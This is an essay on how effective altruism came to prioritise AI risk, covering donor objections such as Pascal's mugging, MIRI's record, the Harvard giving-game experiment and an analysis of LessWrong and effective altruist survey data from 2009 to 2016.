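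The donor could also have said that only living people matter. Many effective altruists disagreed, and on figures like Wiblin's, AI safety might compete with bed nets even if only living people counted. The remaining objection is that the risk is small or that nobody knows how to reduce it. This may be right, but someone who makes it is judging AI worse than other causes by the comparison effective altruists are supposed to apply to every cause, and AI would rank higher if the estimates became more favorable.

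Cause neutrality made many other causes equally eligible, but most of them never had much of a following. NASA had done more than MIRI to reduce a measurable risk of extinction, but it sent no one to present its work at the Summit. An argument about the far future gave effective altruists a reason to look for neglected dangers, and the rationalists, the community closest to them, had spent a decade thinking about AI risk.

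### AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Before 2014, GiveWell had funded only global health and development. In 2022, work on the long-term future and existential risk received 34.3% of effective altruist funding, according to the EA Forum's figures.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI after years of covering many causes. It acknowledged that people might disagree if they had different expectations about how soon advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and described itself as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. By August 2026, its website's index listed a guide to AI ahead of its career guide. MacAskill has also turned to AI. Forethought, a research organisation, lists *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, among its work on the long-term future.

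## Who resisted giving AI risk priority, and on what grounds?

Most of the people who resisted belonged to the movement. Peter Wildeford accepted Bostrom's argument that the far future matters most, but in the summer of 2013 he decided to go back to giving to GiveWell's top charities. He doubted that donors to more speculative causes could know whether their money helped. Dylan Matthews, who wrote the best-known criticism two years later, also shared the movement's aims. He thought that supporters of AI safety relied on tiny probabilities and had personal reasons to like the conclusion. Others feared that the subject would put off recruits, or draw attention away from the poor and from animals.

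### Unproven causes

Wildeford (2013), in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, argued that donors to speculative causes have to rely on common sense and rough calculations, both of which had done badly even with ordinary charities. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach, its top choice in 2009, saved a life for under $1,000. After investigating further, GiveWell was not sure that the charity had achieved anything. People could visit and measure VillageReach's programme, so Wildeford expected estimates about the far future to be even worse.

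Supporters of such causes often said that their estimates could be 1,000 times too high and the cause would still be better than the alternatives. Wildeford replied that mortgage securities in the financial crisis defaulted about 200 times as often as the rating agencies had predicted, even though the field had plenty of data. Like Karnofsky, he also distrusted plans that depend on many separate steps going right.

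Wildeford compared giving to a speculative cause with buying a $2 lottery ticket for a $100 prize without knowing the odds. The ticket is worth $10 if the chance of winning is one in ten, but only about 67 cents if it is one in 150. He did not want to buy it, but someone who thinks the two odds equally likely should value the ticket at more than $5 and buy it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, one reader noted that we distrust lotteries because the organiser sets the rules in order to win, which is not true of research. Another thought that shares in an unusual start-up were a better comparison.

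In his second post, *What would it take to prove a speculative cause*, Wildeford asked what evidence would be enough. Readers objected that the Against Malaria Foundation was also unproven in the sense that should matter to him. Trials show that bed nets save children now, but nobody knows how saving them affects the distant future. This is a strong reply to Wildeford, who agreed that the distant future matters most, but it has no force against a donor who simply wants fewer children to die of malaria.

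Within weeks Wildeford had given up part of his position. He no longer thought a cause had to reach some threshold of evidence, and he accepted expected value calculations from people who stayed sceptical of their own figures and kept measuring. When a reader asked about scanning the sky for asteroids, which nobody will ever test in a randomised trial, he replied that he did not insist on such trials. He decided to put all his donations into finding out what works, and none into bed nets. He still believed that when people are very uncertain, they should pay for information before committing to the option they favour.

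Ten years later he was working on AI. In *AMA*, an "ask me anything" session on the EA Forum in July 2023, Wildeford (2023) called AI risk urgent and large even among existential risks. He gave a 10% chance that by 2100 a rogue AI would control the world or have killed everyone, and a 73% chance that the world would look broadly as it did in 2023. He donated $1,000 each to three groups working on AI policy and to The Humane League, an animal charity. In 2024 a reader searched his old posts for when he had changed his mind and could not find it.

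Part of his objection no longer holds. In 2013 Peter Norvig, co-author of the leading AI textbook, told Muehlhauser he was fairly confident that AI was hundreds of years away. By 2026 AI systems could do work without help that would take a skilled programmer days, and could prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Expert opinion has also shifted. In 2023 hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think the danger is exaggerated, but a donor can no longer dismiss it on the grounds that experts don't take it seriously.

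Wildeford, however, doubted that donors knew how to help, and progress in AI cannot show that they did. Many people who discussed AI risk on Scott Alexander's blog in 2015 thought it was too early to do useful work on it. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards where German spies could not read them. Some of the early work on machines with explicit utility functions now looks similarly outdated. But Paul Christiano, who was part of the LessWrong circle, led the work behind a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences, and companies now use descendants of that method to make chatbots helpful. The early donors may have done more good by supporting people than by paying for particular results.

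No one has found a reliable way to quantify the risk. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls such figures speculative and cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be verified by experiment.

### Doubts about MIRI

Some of these objections were about AI risk, and others were about MIRI, the organisation that most donors associated with it. Karnofsky's 2012 review was largely about MIRI. Wildeford used MIRI as one of several examples, along with cultural exchanges between America and China to prevent nuclear war.

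One LessWrong reader asked how anyone would know if MIRI were like the social programmes that sound sensible but turn out to do nothing. Someone suggested it would be a bad sign if MIRI's research brought diminishing returns whatever it tried, if outsiders made surprising progress on its problems, or if independent reviewers kept rejecting its assumptions. Another reader thought the best test was probably to give MIRI $150 million for research and wait 15 to 20 years, which would not help a donor deciding where to give a few thousand dollars that Christmas.

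In 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that the research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and since 2024 MIRI has concentrated on persuading governments and the public that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. People who doubted its research therefore have a good case, but the failure of one group's programme is weak evidence about the danger. Karnofsky and his colleagues noted that Stuart Russell had expressed similar concerns, and Russell's standing in AI did not depend on MIRI. Wildeford did not include MIRI among the AI groups he chose to support in 2023.

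### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging, which Karnofsky had raised in 2012, is the problem that expected value can favor accepting a very unlikely promise if the promised reward is large enough. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to bring you $1 million tomorrow. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he will do it, so his promise is worth a tenth of a cent and you keep your money. He then raises his offer to $1 trillion. If you still think the chance is one in a billion, the promise is worth $1,000, and by expected value you should give him the $100.

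One solution is to trust bigger promises less. If you think the chance of getting the trillion is only one in a quadrillion, the promise is again worth a tenth of a cent. Karnofsky's method of adjusting expected-value estimates has this effect on extreme claims. But this solution works only if your trust shrinks at least as fast as the promises grow, and it is hard to say why it always should. Yudkowsky, who came up with the problem, presented it as an unsolved puzzle and did not recommend paying the mugger.

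Matthews thought the argument he heard for AI risk at EA Global was a form of Pascal's mugging. When he questioned the attention to AI, people told him that even a very small chance of reducing the risk was worth more than ending poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. He answered that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", including giving $10 to a wizard who says he needs it to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints the passage.

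Matthews also considered a $1,000 donation to MIRI. If it lowered the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, but if it lowered the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵, it would save only a ten-trillionth of a life. He did not believe anybody understood AI well enough to say which figure was closer to the truth.

Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that people can rule out the second figure because hardly anything is that unlikely. For comparison, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. In that second, a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. Trump and Sanders have just tied in the presidential election, and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵. He concluded that Matthews began with a feeling that the charities were not very good and added zeroes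 until the calculation supported it.

In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Carey (2015) argued that Matthews had confused being unsure about something with being almost certain that it is false. Like Bostrom, he compared work on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential campaign, which people don't call a Pascal's mugging even though one volunteer is very unlikely to change the result. He quoted Robert Wiblin's estimate that the chance is between one in 100,000 and one in ten million.

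Wiblin's later figures for AI safety imply that $1,000 lowers the risk by about one in ten billion. That is 10⁵⁵ times as large as Matthews's lower figure, and large enough for AI safety to compete with bed nets without counting the 10⁵² future people. But Wiblin's figures were partly guesses, and later critics have complained that supporters choose a modest-looking figure such as 1% and then treat it as needing no evidence.

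In the comments on Carey's post, readers defended Matthews. They said he had never claimed that MIRI used the argument, only that people at the conference did, and one said he had heard it there too. Another reader said that to escape the mugging, Carey had to show that human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence, that this would probably be bad, and that somebody had a credible chance of changing the outcome. The reader had seen good arguments only for the second. Carey admitted that the third was harder. He could point to some interesting theory, a popular book, money from billionaires and meetings with governments, but "none yet shows the path to friendly AI".

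Matthews had also asked whether human-level AI was possible, and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey cited surveys in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050. A reader objected, correctly, that such predictions had a terrible record, but the researchers now look too cautious, if anything. The advances of 2025 and 2026 have settled whether human-level AI is possible and made the danger harder to dismiss as a one-in-a-billion fantasy. They have not solved Pascal's mugging, which is still a problem for anyone who would give to a project because the possible benefit is enormous, however unlikely success may be.

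### Could safety research make things worse?

Matthews also objected that he could think of few ways to work on AI safety other than doing more AI research, which might bring the catastrophe closer. Karnofsky had worried about this too. Carey answered that people could also organise researchers, advise politicians and study how AI was likely to develop. He argued that the aim had for years been to advance safety faster than raw intelligence, and that it would be odd if every possible approach increased the danger.

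Later events have supported the objection that alarm about AI might speed up its development more than they have supported the others. Four months after he spoke about the danger at EA Global, Musk helped found OpenAI, which promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Both companies are now among the leading developers of the technology that worried their founders. Their defenders say that somebody would have built it anyway and that careful people should lead. Nobody can test that claim, but it was reasonable for a donor in 2015 to fear that raising alarm would speed up AI.

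### Technologists and their interests

The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted Matthews as saying that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". In his view, its computer scientists had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was computer science. He thought a movement made up largely of white men from the technology industry was likely to have blind spots.

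Wildeford had noticed something similar in 2013. He thought effective altruists and LessWrong readers saw existential risk as cool and high-status, and saving a life with a bed net as boring. One commenter laughed at this, because the Gates Foundation and almost everyone else cared far more about poverty. But people mostly want the respect of the few hundred people they know. Another commenter agreed that the appeal of impressive claims was a real bias, and said it was "certainly what pushed me into working for the FHI", Bostrom's institute.

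Carey replied that critics dismissed people worried about AI whatever their background, calling them ignorant if they were not computer scientists and self-serving if they were. He also thought that the histories of the leading figures contradicted the charge of self-interest. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and ended up trying to make it safe, and Russell had built his career on AI before he began to warn about it. Some people had gone into computer science because they were already worried. A reader added that the same complaint would apply to anyone who had cared about animals or poverty before joining the movement.

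Matthews's suspicion is a good reason not to be impressed that a room full of programmers agrees about AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Self-interest doesn't easily explain Hinton's case, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. But some of the movement's donors have a larger financial stake in AI than they had in 2015. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation funds much of effective altruism, took part in it. They may have invested because they thought a careful company should succeed, but they also stand to gain if it does, and this conflict of interest grows as AI improves.

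### The Harvard giving games

Some effective altruists thought AI risk might be important but was a bad way to introduce the movement. In spring 2014, the student group Harvard Effective Altruism tested this at the exit of a dining hall used mostly by first-year students. Members handed each student a dollar and had them choose on a laptop which of three charities to give it to. They then asked the student to explain the choice, described their group, and invited the student to join its email list or The Life You Can Save's.

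Each student saw one of three sets of charities, picked at random. The first consisted of the Against Malaria Foundation, a deworming charity and GiveDirectly. The second was the same, with a line about cost-effectiveness added to each description. The third kept the malaria charity but replaced the others with MIRI and 80,000 Hours. HEA (2014) reported these results:

| | Poverty charities | Poverty charities with cost-effectiveness | Malaria charity, MIRI and 80,000 Hours |
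|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 58 | 59 | 62 |
| Joined the Harvard group's list | 36 (62%) | 28 (47%) | 26 (42%) |
| Joined The Life You Can Save's list | 21 (36%) | 16 (27%) | 13 (21%) |

The students concluded that poverty charities attracted more interest. If the choice of charities had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 62% and 42% would have appeared by chance about 3% of the time. But they made four comparisons, and the other three differences could more easily have been due to chance. MIRI may not have caused the lower interest, because the third set also included 80,000 Hours. Adding a line about cost-effectiveness to the poverty charities seems to have reduced sign-ups almost as much as including MIRI. The group admitted that it could not tell whether students disliked the information or just the longer text.

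So the experiment gives only weak support to a view that few people disputed. In his reply to Matthews, Alexander agreed that existential risk was not the most useful public face for effective altruism, and said that even Yudkowsky thought so. The experiment also counted only email addresses. Nobody tracked what the students did afterward, and one who joined because of MIRI might have been more likely to become a researcher than one who joined because of deworming.

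Using global poverty to recruit people also exposed the movement to charges of dishonesty. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* later accused it of attracting people this way and then converting them to "AI doomerism". The phrase "bait-and-switch" is unfair to the many members who changed their minds in public and over years, but it would fit a recruiter who believed that AI mattered most and talked about bed nets because they were popular. Other effective altruists have suggested being direct. A commenter on *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* welcomed the post as a demonstration that the case for working on existential risk needs no premise about distant generations. That pitch is easier to make now that students use AI every day, so the Harvard figures, from a time when hardly any of them did, are a poor guide to how they would respond.

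### Poverty and animals

Several people at EA Global told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with extinction. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible. They pointed out that a minority of the movement worked on AI and that several of its main organisations still concentrated on poor countries. They also cited the long-run benefits of better health and education.

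This answer was sincere, but it avoided the difficulty. Someone who counts 10⁵² possible people equally with the living must conclude that the direct benefits of ending poverty are comparatively minute. A reader of Alexander's blog thought that if effective altruists were going to ignore real suffering for the sake of hypothetical unborn billions, they had gone wrong somewhere. The phrase was still in use in April 2026, when 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, quoted an academic who applied it to poverty as seen from a longtermist point of view.

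Matthews also worried about animals, and Alexander replied effectively that critics could make a similar case against that cause. They could say that nobody should care about chickens while millions of families lived on the minimum wage, and that a movement which did so would never attract ordinary people. Alexander compared Matthews to a train passenger who cheers when the driver speeds past someone else's station, not realising that the driver will not stop at his own. Animal advocates could not easily use Wildeford's objection either, because in 2013 he had listed reducing animal suffering among the speculative causes.

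The advocates and the poverty donors were both reasonable to fear losing attention. *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast episode with the philosopher David Thorstad, describes a growing share of the movement's attention and money shifting from global health to existential risk. But the total amount of money has also grown. Effective altruists moved $28 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014, according to the Huffington Post, and in recent years GiveWell has directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Poor people have therefore received much more from the movement than when Matthews wrote, though they might have received even more if AI had never become a cause.

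Faster progress in AI weakens one part of this objection. If a catastrophe could come within a few decades, its victims would include the children bed nets save, so even a donor who cares only about living people has a reason to prevent it. Such a donor may still prefer saving a particular child from malaria to very slightly reducing a danger to everyone. Alexander, who defended the arithmetic against Matthews, gave less than a third of his own donations to charities working on existential risk. He said he could not justify this and that it kept him sane.

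## How large was the overlap, and how many ranked AI risk highly?

In November 2012 Scott Alexander asked LessWrong's readers which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Of the 1,195 people who took his survey, 23% chose an engineered pandemic and 13.5% chose "unfriendly AI". In a 2014 survey by Peter Wildeford and several colleagues, 813 people counted themselves as effective altruists. Of these, 332 supported work on AI risk and 579 supported work on poverty.

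Both surveys used convenience samples, drawn from whoever was easy to reach, so their proportions may not match those of the whole community. People disputed whether the results of the survey of effective altruists meant anything.

### What LessWrong's readers feared

According to LessWrong's *Surveys*, Alexander ran the site's surveys from 2009 to 2014, and a member called namespace published the analysis of the 2016 survey.

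| Year | Respondents | Called themselves effective altruists | Disaster chosen most often | Chose unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | not asked | no ranking published | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | not asked | engineered pandemic, 17.8% | 16.5% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | not asked | engineered pandemic, 23.0% | 13.5% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 468 (28.6%) | engineered pandemic, 22.8% | 14.2% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 422 (28.1%) | engineered pandemic, 20.6% | 16.2% |
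| 2016 | about 3,070 | 665 (39.2%) | engineered pandemic, 22.5% | 17.2% |

The last row is not comparable with the others. Alexander calculated percentages from everyone who took the survey, including people who skipped the question, whereas namespace used only those who answered it. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* therefore reports a one-percentage-point rise for AI since 2014 that did not happen. Among people who picked one of the listed disasters, AI's share was 18% in 2011, 15% in 2012 and 2013, and 18% in 2014 and 2016. So LessWrong's readers did not become noticeably more likely to rank AI risk first during the years when effective altruists took it up.

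The results surprised some readers. One thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, because more than twice as many people had read most of the Sequences as had chosen AI. Another replied that if 83.5% had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink. A third found that 14.4% of the people who worked with computers chose AI in 2012, only slightly more than the 13.5% of all respondents. This is some evidence against the theory that programmers worry about AI because it flatters their profession.

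Closeness to the site seems to have mattered more than profession. In the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, a reader combined three measures for 822 respondents: how long they had been in the community, how much of the Sequences they had read, and how many points other members had given their posts. People who scored high were more likely to choose AI and thought a catastrophe before 2100 more likely. Perhaps the Sequences persuaded them, or perhaps people who already worried about AI stayed longer.

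### Why the question understates concern about AI

Someone could think AI the most important problem in the world and still answer "pandemic", because Alexander asked about killing 90% of humanity rather than about extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports estimates from participants at an Oxford conference on such risks in July 2008. The median estimates were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100 and a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would. For human extinction, they were 2% for the pandemic and 5% for AI. The participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, while a pandemic would probably leave survivors.

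The 2100 deadline also made respondents less likely to choose AI. In 2014, the median date given for the singularity was 2090, and a quarter of those who gave a date chose 2150 or later. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 has no reason to name it as the most likely disaster before 2100, even if they are very worried about it.

Respondents that year also rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at an average of 3.9 out of 5, and their belief in MIRI's effectiveness at 3.2. Many readers who did not choose AI must therefore have thought MIRI's work worth doing, although they were less sure that MIRI was doing it well.

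In *2014 Survey Results*, Alexander wrote that, oddly, people who believed more in global catastrophic risk agreed less with MIRI's mission. He seems to have interpreted the correlation backwards. In other years the question asked for the chance of reaching 2100 *without* a catastrophe, and the average answer in 2014, 72%, fits that wording. If the 2014 question was worded the same way, people who agreed with MIRI were somewhat more likely to expect a catastrophe, as one would suppose. In all six surveys, the median answer was an 80% chance of avoiding one.

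### How many readers were effective altruists?

The 2009 survey took place before effective altruism had a name, but Alexander asked about aid to Africa. Of the 146 people with an opinion, 24 thought it almost always good and 42 almost always bad. The other 80 thought it could be good, but only in the few cases where somebody did it right (*Survey Results*). This last view is close to GiveWell's, though few of these readers could have got it from GiveWell.

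When Alexander first asked about effective altruism, in 2013, 468 people said they were effective altruists and 883 said they were not, so 35% of those who answered identified as effective altruists. The share was 36% in 2014 and 39% in 2016, a much smaller rise than the 11 percentage points in the 2016 analysis. In 2014, only 191 respondents took part in the effective altruist community, fewer than half as many as called themselves effective altruists.

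The overlap was larger among people who met or talked socially. In the 2016 survey, 38% of those who said they belonged to LessWrong itself were effective altruists, compared with 50% of those who went to its meetups and 59% of those in rationalist Facebook groups. The survey had "diaspora" in its title because many readers had by then left the site for other blogs and social media.

The surveys also give a little evidence of how people found LessWrong. In 2013, 400 respondents had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, and 33 through Muehlhauser's old blog on atheism. Only two people named GiveWell as the site that referred them, and two named Felicifia. Some may have come from GiveWell less directly, but there is no sign that many donors to poverty charities found LessWrong that way.

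### Where the readers gave their money

Self-described effective altruists on LessWrong gave far more to MIRI and CFAR than other readers did. In 2013 they gave an average of $2,503 to charity, including $800 to MIRI or CFAR. Other respondents gave an average of $523, including $53 to those two. These averages imply that effective altruists supplied nearly 90% of what respondents gave to MIRI and CFAR. But a few large gifts can greatly raise an average, and the median respondent gave the two organisations nothing.

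Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for statistical analyses, found in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* that the median effective altruist in LessWrong's survey gave $100 to charity, compared with $42.50 for everyone else. Gwern combined the 2013 answers with those of people new to the survey in 2014 to check a LessWrong critic's claim that the median effective altruist in the survey gave nothing. Older people and people with higher incomes gave more, and many effective altruists were students. Gwern estimated that effective altruists gave about three times as much as other people of the same age and income.

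That estimate rests on only 347 people who had answered every question it needed. Gwern also pointed out that there were hardly any older effective altruists to study. If a 20-year-old gives $60 instead of $20 because of effective altruism, but would have given $50,000 at 50 anyway, the movement has achieved very little and may just have reached a generous person early.

By 2016 the sums were larger, and the four poverty charities listed in the survey received about 42% of the money. About 250 respondents had given $484,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation over the past year, and 100 had given $142,000 to MIRI. GiveDirectly received $154,000. Even on LessWrong, malaria nets received more than three times as much as MIRI, at a time when critics were complaining that AI was taking money from the poor.

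### The first large survey of effective altruists

The organisations .impact and Charity Science opened their survey in May 2014. In the announcement, *2014 survey of effective altruists*, the organiser guessed that over 70% of respondents would be male and that most of their donations would go to poverty charities. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford (now Wildeford), Reese (now Jacy Anthis) and colleagues, presents the results. Men made up 75% of respondents who gave their gender.

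The survey page had 2,408 visitors, but only 1,146 of them answered the question of whether they could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists. Of these, 813 said yes, including about a dozen who had never heard the term.

Of the 813 respondents, 255 (31%) had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. Another 119 heard of it from a friend, 82 from Giving What We Can, 41 from 80,000 Hours, 39 from GiveWell and 37 from Singer's TED talk. Felicifia and CFAR, which both mattered to people who became prominent, had introduced three people each. More respondents also credited LessWrong (316) than GiveWell (267) with getting them more involved.

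Most members were not part of a close circle. Of the 813, 59% had five or fewer friends who were effective altruists, and 10% had more than twenty. Those with few such friends probably learned about other causes mainly by reading.

They could tick as many causes as they liked:

| Cause | Supporters | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Metacharity (work that helps other charitable work) | 422 | 52% |
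| Rationality or science | 411 | 51% |
| Research on which causes matter most | 345 | 42% |
| AI risk | 332 | 41% |
| Environment | 317 | 39% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Other concerns about the far future | 233 | 29% |

AI risk had slightly more supporters than all other existential risks together, and more than animal causes, which had a longer history in the movement. But respondents ticked more than four causes each on average, so the 41% who ticked AI did not necessarily rank it first. That figure is also not comparable with the 13.5% on LessWrong, where readers had to choose a single disaster.

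How the causes are grouped also affects their order. Hurford and colleagues found that 441 people supported at least one of AI, other existential risks and the far future. That is fewer than supported poverty, but 616 supported at least one of metacharity, rationality and research on causes. One reader objected that the form had offered "improving rationality or science" as a single option, when he strongly favoured better science but cared little about CFAR. Wildeford agreed that combining them had been a mistake.

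Donating to a cause is stronger evidence of support than ticking it on a survey. In 2013, 211 of these effective altruists gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, 114 to a charity that treats worm infections, 101 to GiveDirectly and 77 to MIRI, which came fourth. Although AI risk had more than half as many supporters as poverty, MIRI had only about a third as many donors as the Against Malaria Foundation. Donor counts are a poor guide to how much money each charity received, because one person gave $2 million of the $5.23 million that respondents reported giving that year.

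### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, who had given the team feedback before publication, argued in the comments on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that most of the data was uninterpretable. He compared the survey to an imaginary one of Christians in Oxford. The Catholic priest promises to mention it in his sermon, the Anglican vicar's secretary says she will put it in the newsletter, and the evangelical pastor declines to publicise it. The results would then suggest that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic and hold Catholic views on abortion.

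LessWrong had advertised the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed it to its members. The team had also tried to get GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism to share it, but failed, partly because of what it called poor planning. Lewis therefore expected the results to lean towards the causes, locations and routes into effective altruism that were common among LessWrong's readers. A larger sample collected in the same way would have had the same bias.

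He also thought that nobody could estimate the size of the error. It would not surprise him if the survey had oversampled LessWrong's readers by only 5–10%, but a factor of three would not surprise him much either. If people who had discovered effective altruism through LessWrong were three times as likely as others to take the survey, correcting for this would reduce their number from 255 to 85 and leave the other 558 respondents unchanged. LessWrong's share would then fall from 31% to about 13% (85 out of 643).

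| If the survey oversampled people from LessWrong | Their true share would be |
|---|---|
| not at all | 31% |
| by 10% | 29% |
| twofold | 19% |
| threefold | 13% |

At the bottom of this range LessWrong would fall behind friends and be about level with Giving What We Can.

The finding that more people supported fighting poverty than working on AI risk is much more reliable. Among respondents who came through LessWrong's link, 66% supported fighting poverty and 45.5% supported reducing existential risk. Among those who came through the effective altruists' Facebook group, the figures were 76% and 40%. If the survey did contain too many LessWrong readers, it probably overstated support for work on AI risk and understated poverty's lead.

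Lewis thought that the survey might have done more harm than good, even as a rough guide. For example, if he believed that half of effective altruists were men and expected the survey to overstate that share by 15 percentage points, a result of 90% should mostly convince him that the survey was more biased than he had thought. He should raise his own estimate only a little, perhaps to 52%. A reader who reasoned less carefully would end up further from the truth. Lewis estimated that members had spent a couple of hundred hours filling in the forms, and he did not think the results were worth that time.

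Another reader replied that the numbers were still useful as minimums, because at least 77 effective altruists had given to MIRI whatever the sampling problems. Lewis agreed, though he did not find most of these minimums surprising. He also thought the sampling problems would distort comparisons between groups less than overall percentages. The team had planned to study how people's route into the movement was related to the causes they supported, but gave this up because respondents could name several groups and several causes, which made the statistics difficult. That analysis would have been better evidence of LessWrong's influence than the 31% figure is.

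### The authors' defence

Hurford and colleagues conceded that they could not know whether their sample was representative, and wrote throughout about "EAs in our sample". They argued that the sample was still more reliable than any one member's impression of the movement, and compared it with whatever other data they could find.

Their best comparison was with 80,000 Hours' survey of its own supporters. Those respondents had most commonly come to effective altruism through the Centre for Effective Altruism, followed by LessWrong, word of mouth, Singer and GiveWell. The 2014 survey had the same five, but with LessWrong first and the Centre second. The order of causes was also similar. Among 80,000 Hours' respondents, global health and poverty came first, then promoting effective altruism, then existential risks, ahead of factory farming.

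This is good evidence that advertising on LessWrong does not fully explain the site's importance. It is weak evidence of the exact share, since the ranking would be the same whether LessWrong had brought in 30% of people or 15%. The Centre's first place is unsurprising because 80,000 Hours was part of it.

The team also offered 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group a chance to win $250 for taking the survey, but only 28 took it. Of those, 39% supported existential risk as a cause, almost the same share as among people who had come through the Facebook link on their own, and 75% supported poverty. The sample was so small that even a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in the share of students was not statistically significant, and the team admitted that the test was close to useless.

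Some comparisons cast doubt on the sample. Giving What We Can had 644 members, but the team counted only 72 respondents who had given 10% of their income, so the survey had probably missed many members. The team also compared respondents who had come through LessWrong with the effective altruists in LessWrong's own 2013 survey. The median donation among non-students was $1,000 in one group and $50 in the other, so the two surveys had evidently reached different people from the same site.

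LessWrong's 2014 survey allows another rough check on the overlap. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world. In the survey, 422 people identified as effective altruists, which would be 21–42% of Todd's total. The 191 who took part in the effective altruist community would make up only 10–19%. LessWrong's share therefore depends heavily on whether the count includes everyone who accepts the label or only those who take part in the community.

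### Errors in the report

The survey team argued that the results could be trusted mainly because people recruited through different channels gave similar answers, so it mattered less if one group was overrepresented. Their own figures leave this in doubt. Support for existential risk as a cause was 45.5% among people who came through LessWrong, 40.0% among those from the Facebook group and 33.9% among those the team had contacted personally. In a table, the team marked the difference as highly significant, with less than one chance in 1,000 of arising by luck. Beside the table, they wrote that LessWrong readers were *not* significantly more likely to support existential risk, although they had written in an earlier passage that those readers were.

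In a standard test on these three groups alone, differences this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The result in the table is stronger, perhaps because that test included all the sources of respondents, some of them very small. The survey gives only weak evidence that LessWrong's readers leaned towards existential risk, and the gap was modest.

Other numbers in the report are also inconsistent. The report gives the number of effective altruists in LessWrong's 2013 survey as 468 in one place and 432 in another. Both are about 35% of those who answered, so the lower figure may come from the public data, which omits people who wanted their answers kept private. The number of people who came to the 2014 survey through LessWrong is given as either 288 or 277. The report also says that 213 people gave to at least one charity and only 95 gave to more than one. That cannot be right,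 because its list of charities adds up to 764 gifts. None of this changes the order of the causes, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

### After 2014

The next survey had the same difficulty. In December 2015, according to LessWrong, Wildeford again asked the site's readers to take part, this time offering a chance to win $250 for their favourite charity. He asked them again for the 2017 survey. Poverty was still the most popular cause in both surveys, although AI had become more popular by 2017.

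LessWrong later became a less important route into effective altruism. In an EA survey from the 2020s, respondents had most commonly first heard of effective altruism through personal contacts (18%), 80,000 Hours (16%), and books, articles and blog posts (13%). By then 80,000 Hours was recommending work on AI, so a newcomer could learn about the risk from an effective altruist organisation without reading LessWrong.

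## Was it a merger, a takeover or a common origin?

By 2015, people who gave to malaria charities and people who worried about AI shared a name, a forum and a conference. They have argued ever since about how this happened. If separate groups merged, their members should have had different concerns before about 2011 and influenced one another afterwards. If rationalists took over a poverty movement, its founders should have had little interest in human extinction until the rationalists arrived. If the movement had a common origin, many of the same people should have cared about both poverty and extinction from the beginning. Some critics believe they did and kept quiet about it.

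### Who founded effective altruism?

Anthis thinks four overlapping communities converged between 2008 and 2012, and he hesitates to call anyone a founder. A company usually has one to three founders, but dozens of people had worked full-time on the research and community-building behind effective altruism before 2012, and very few of its ideas came from a handful of thinkers. He once described himself as a co-founder but stopped after people objected.

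Ryan Carey replied in 2022 that the four communities had not contributed equally. He argued that in the first decade, most of the institutions that held the movement together came from Oxford. He ranked GiveWell and Open Philanthropy second, though he saw them more as sources of grants than as gathering places. The rationalists had supplied many important ideas and people, he thought, but organisations such as CFAR mostly served other rationalists. He ranked Felicifia third or fourth. His low ranking of Felicifia is more credible because he had helped to build it and said he would have loved to take more credit.

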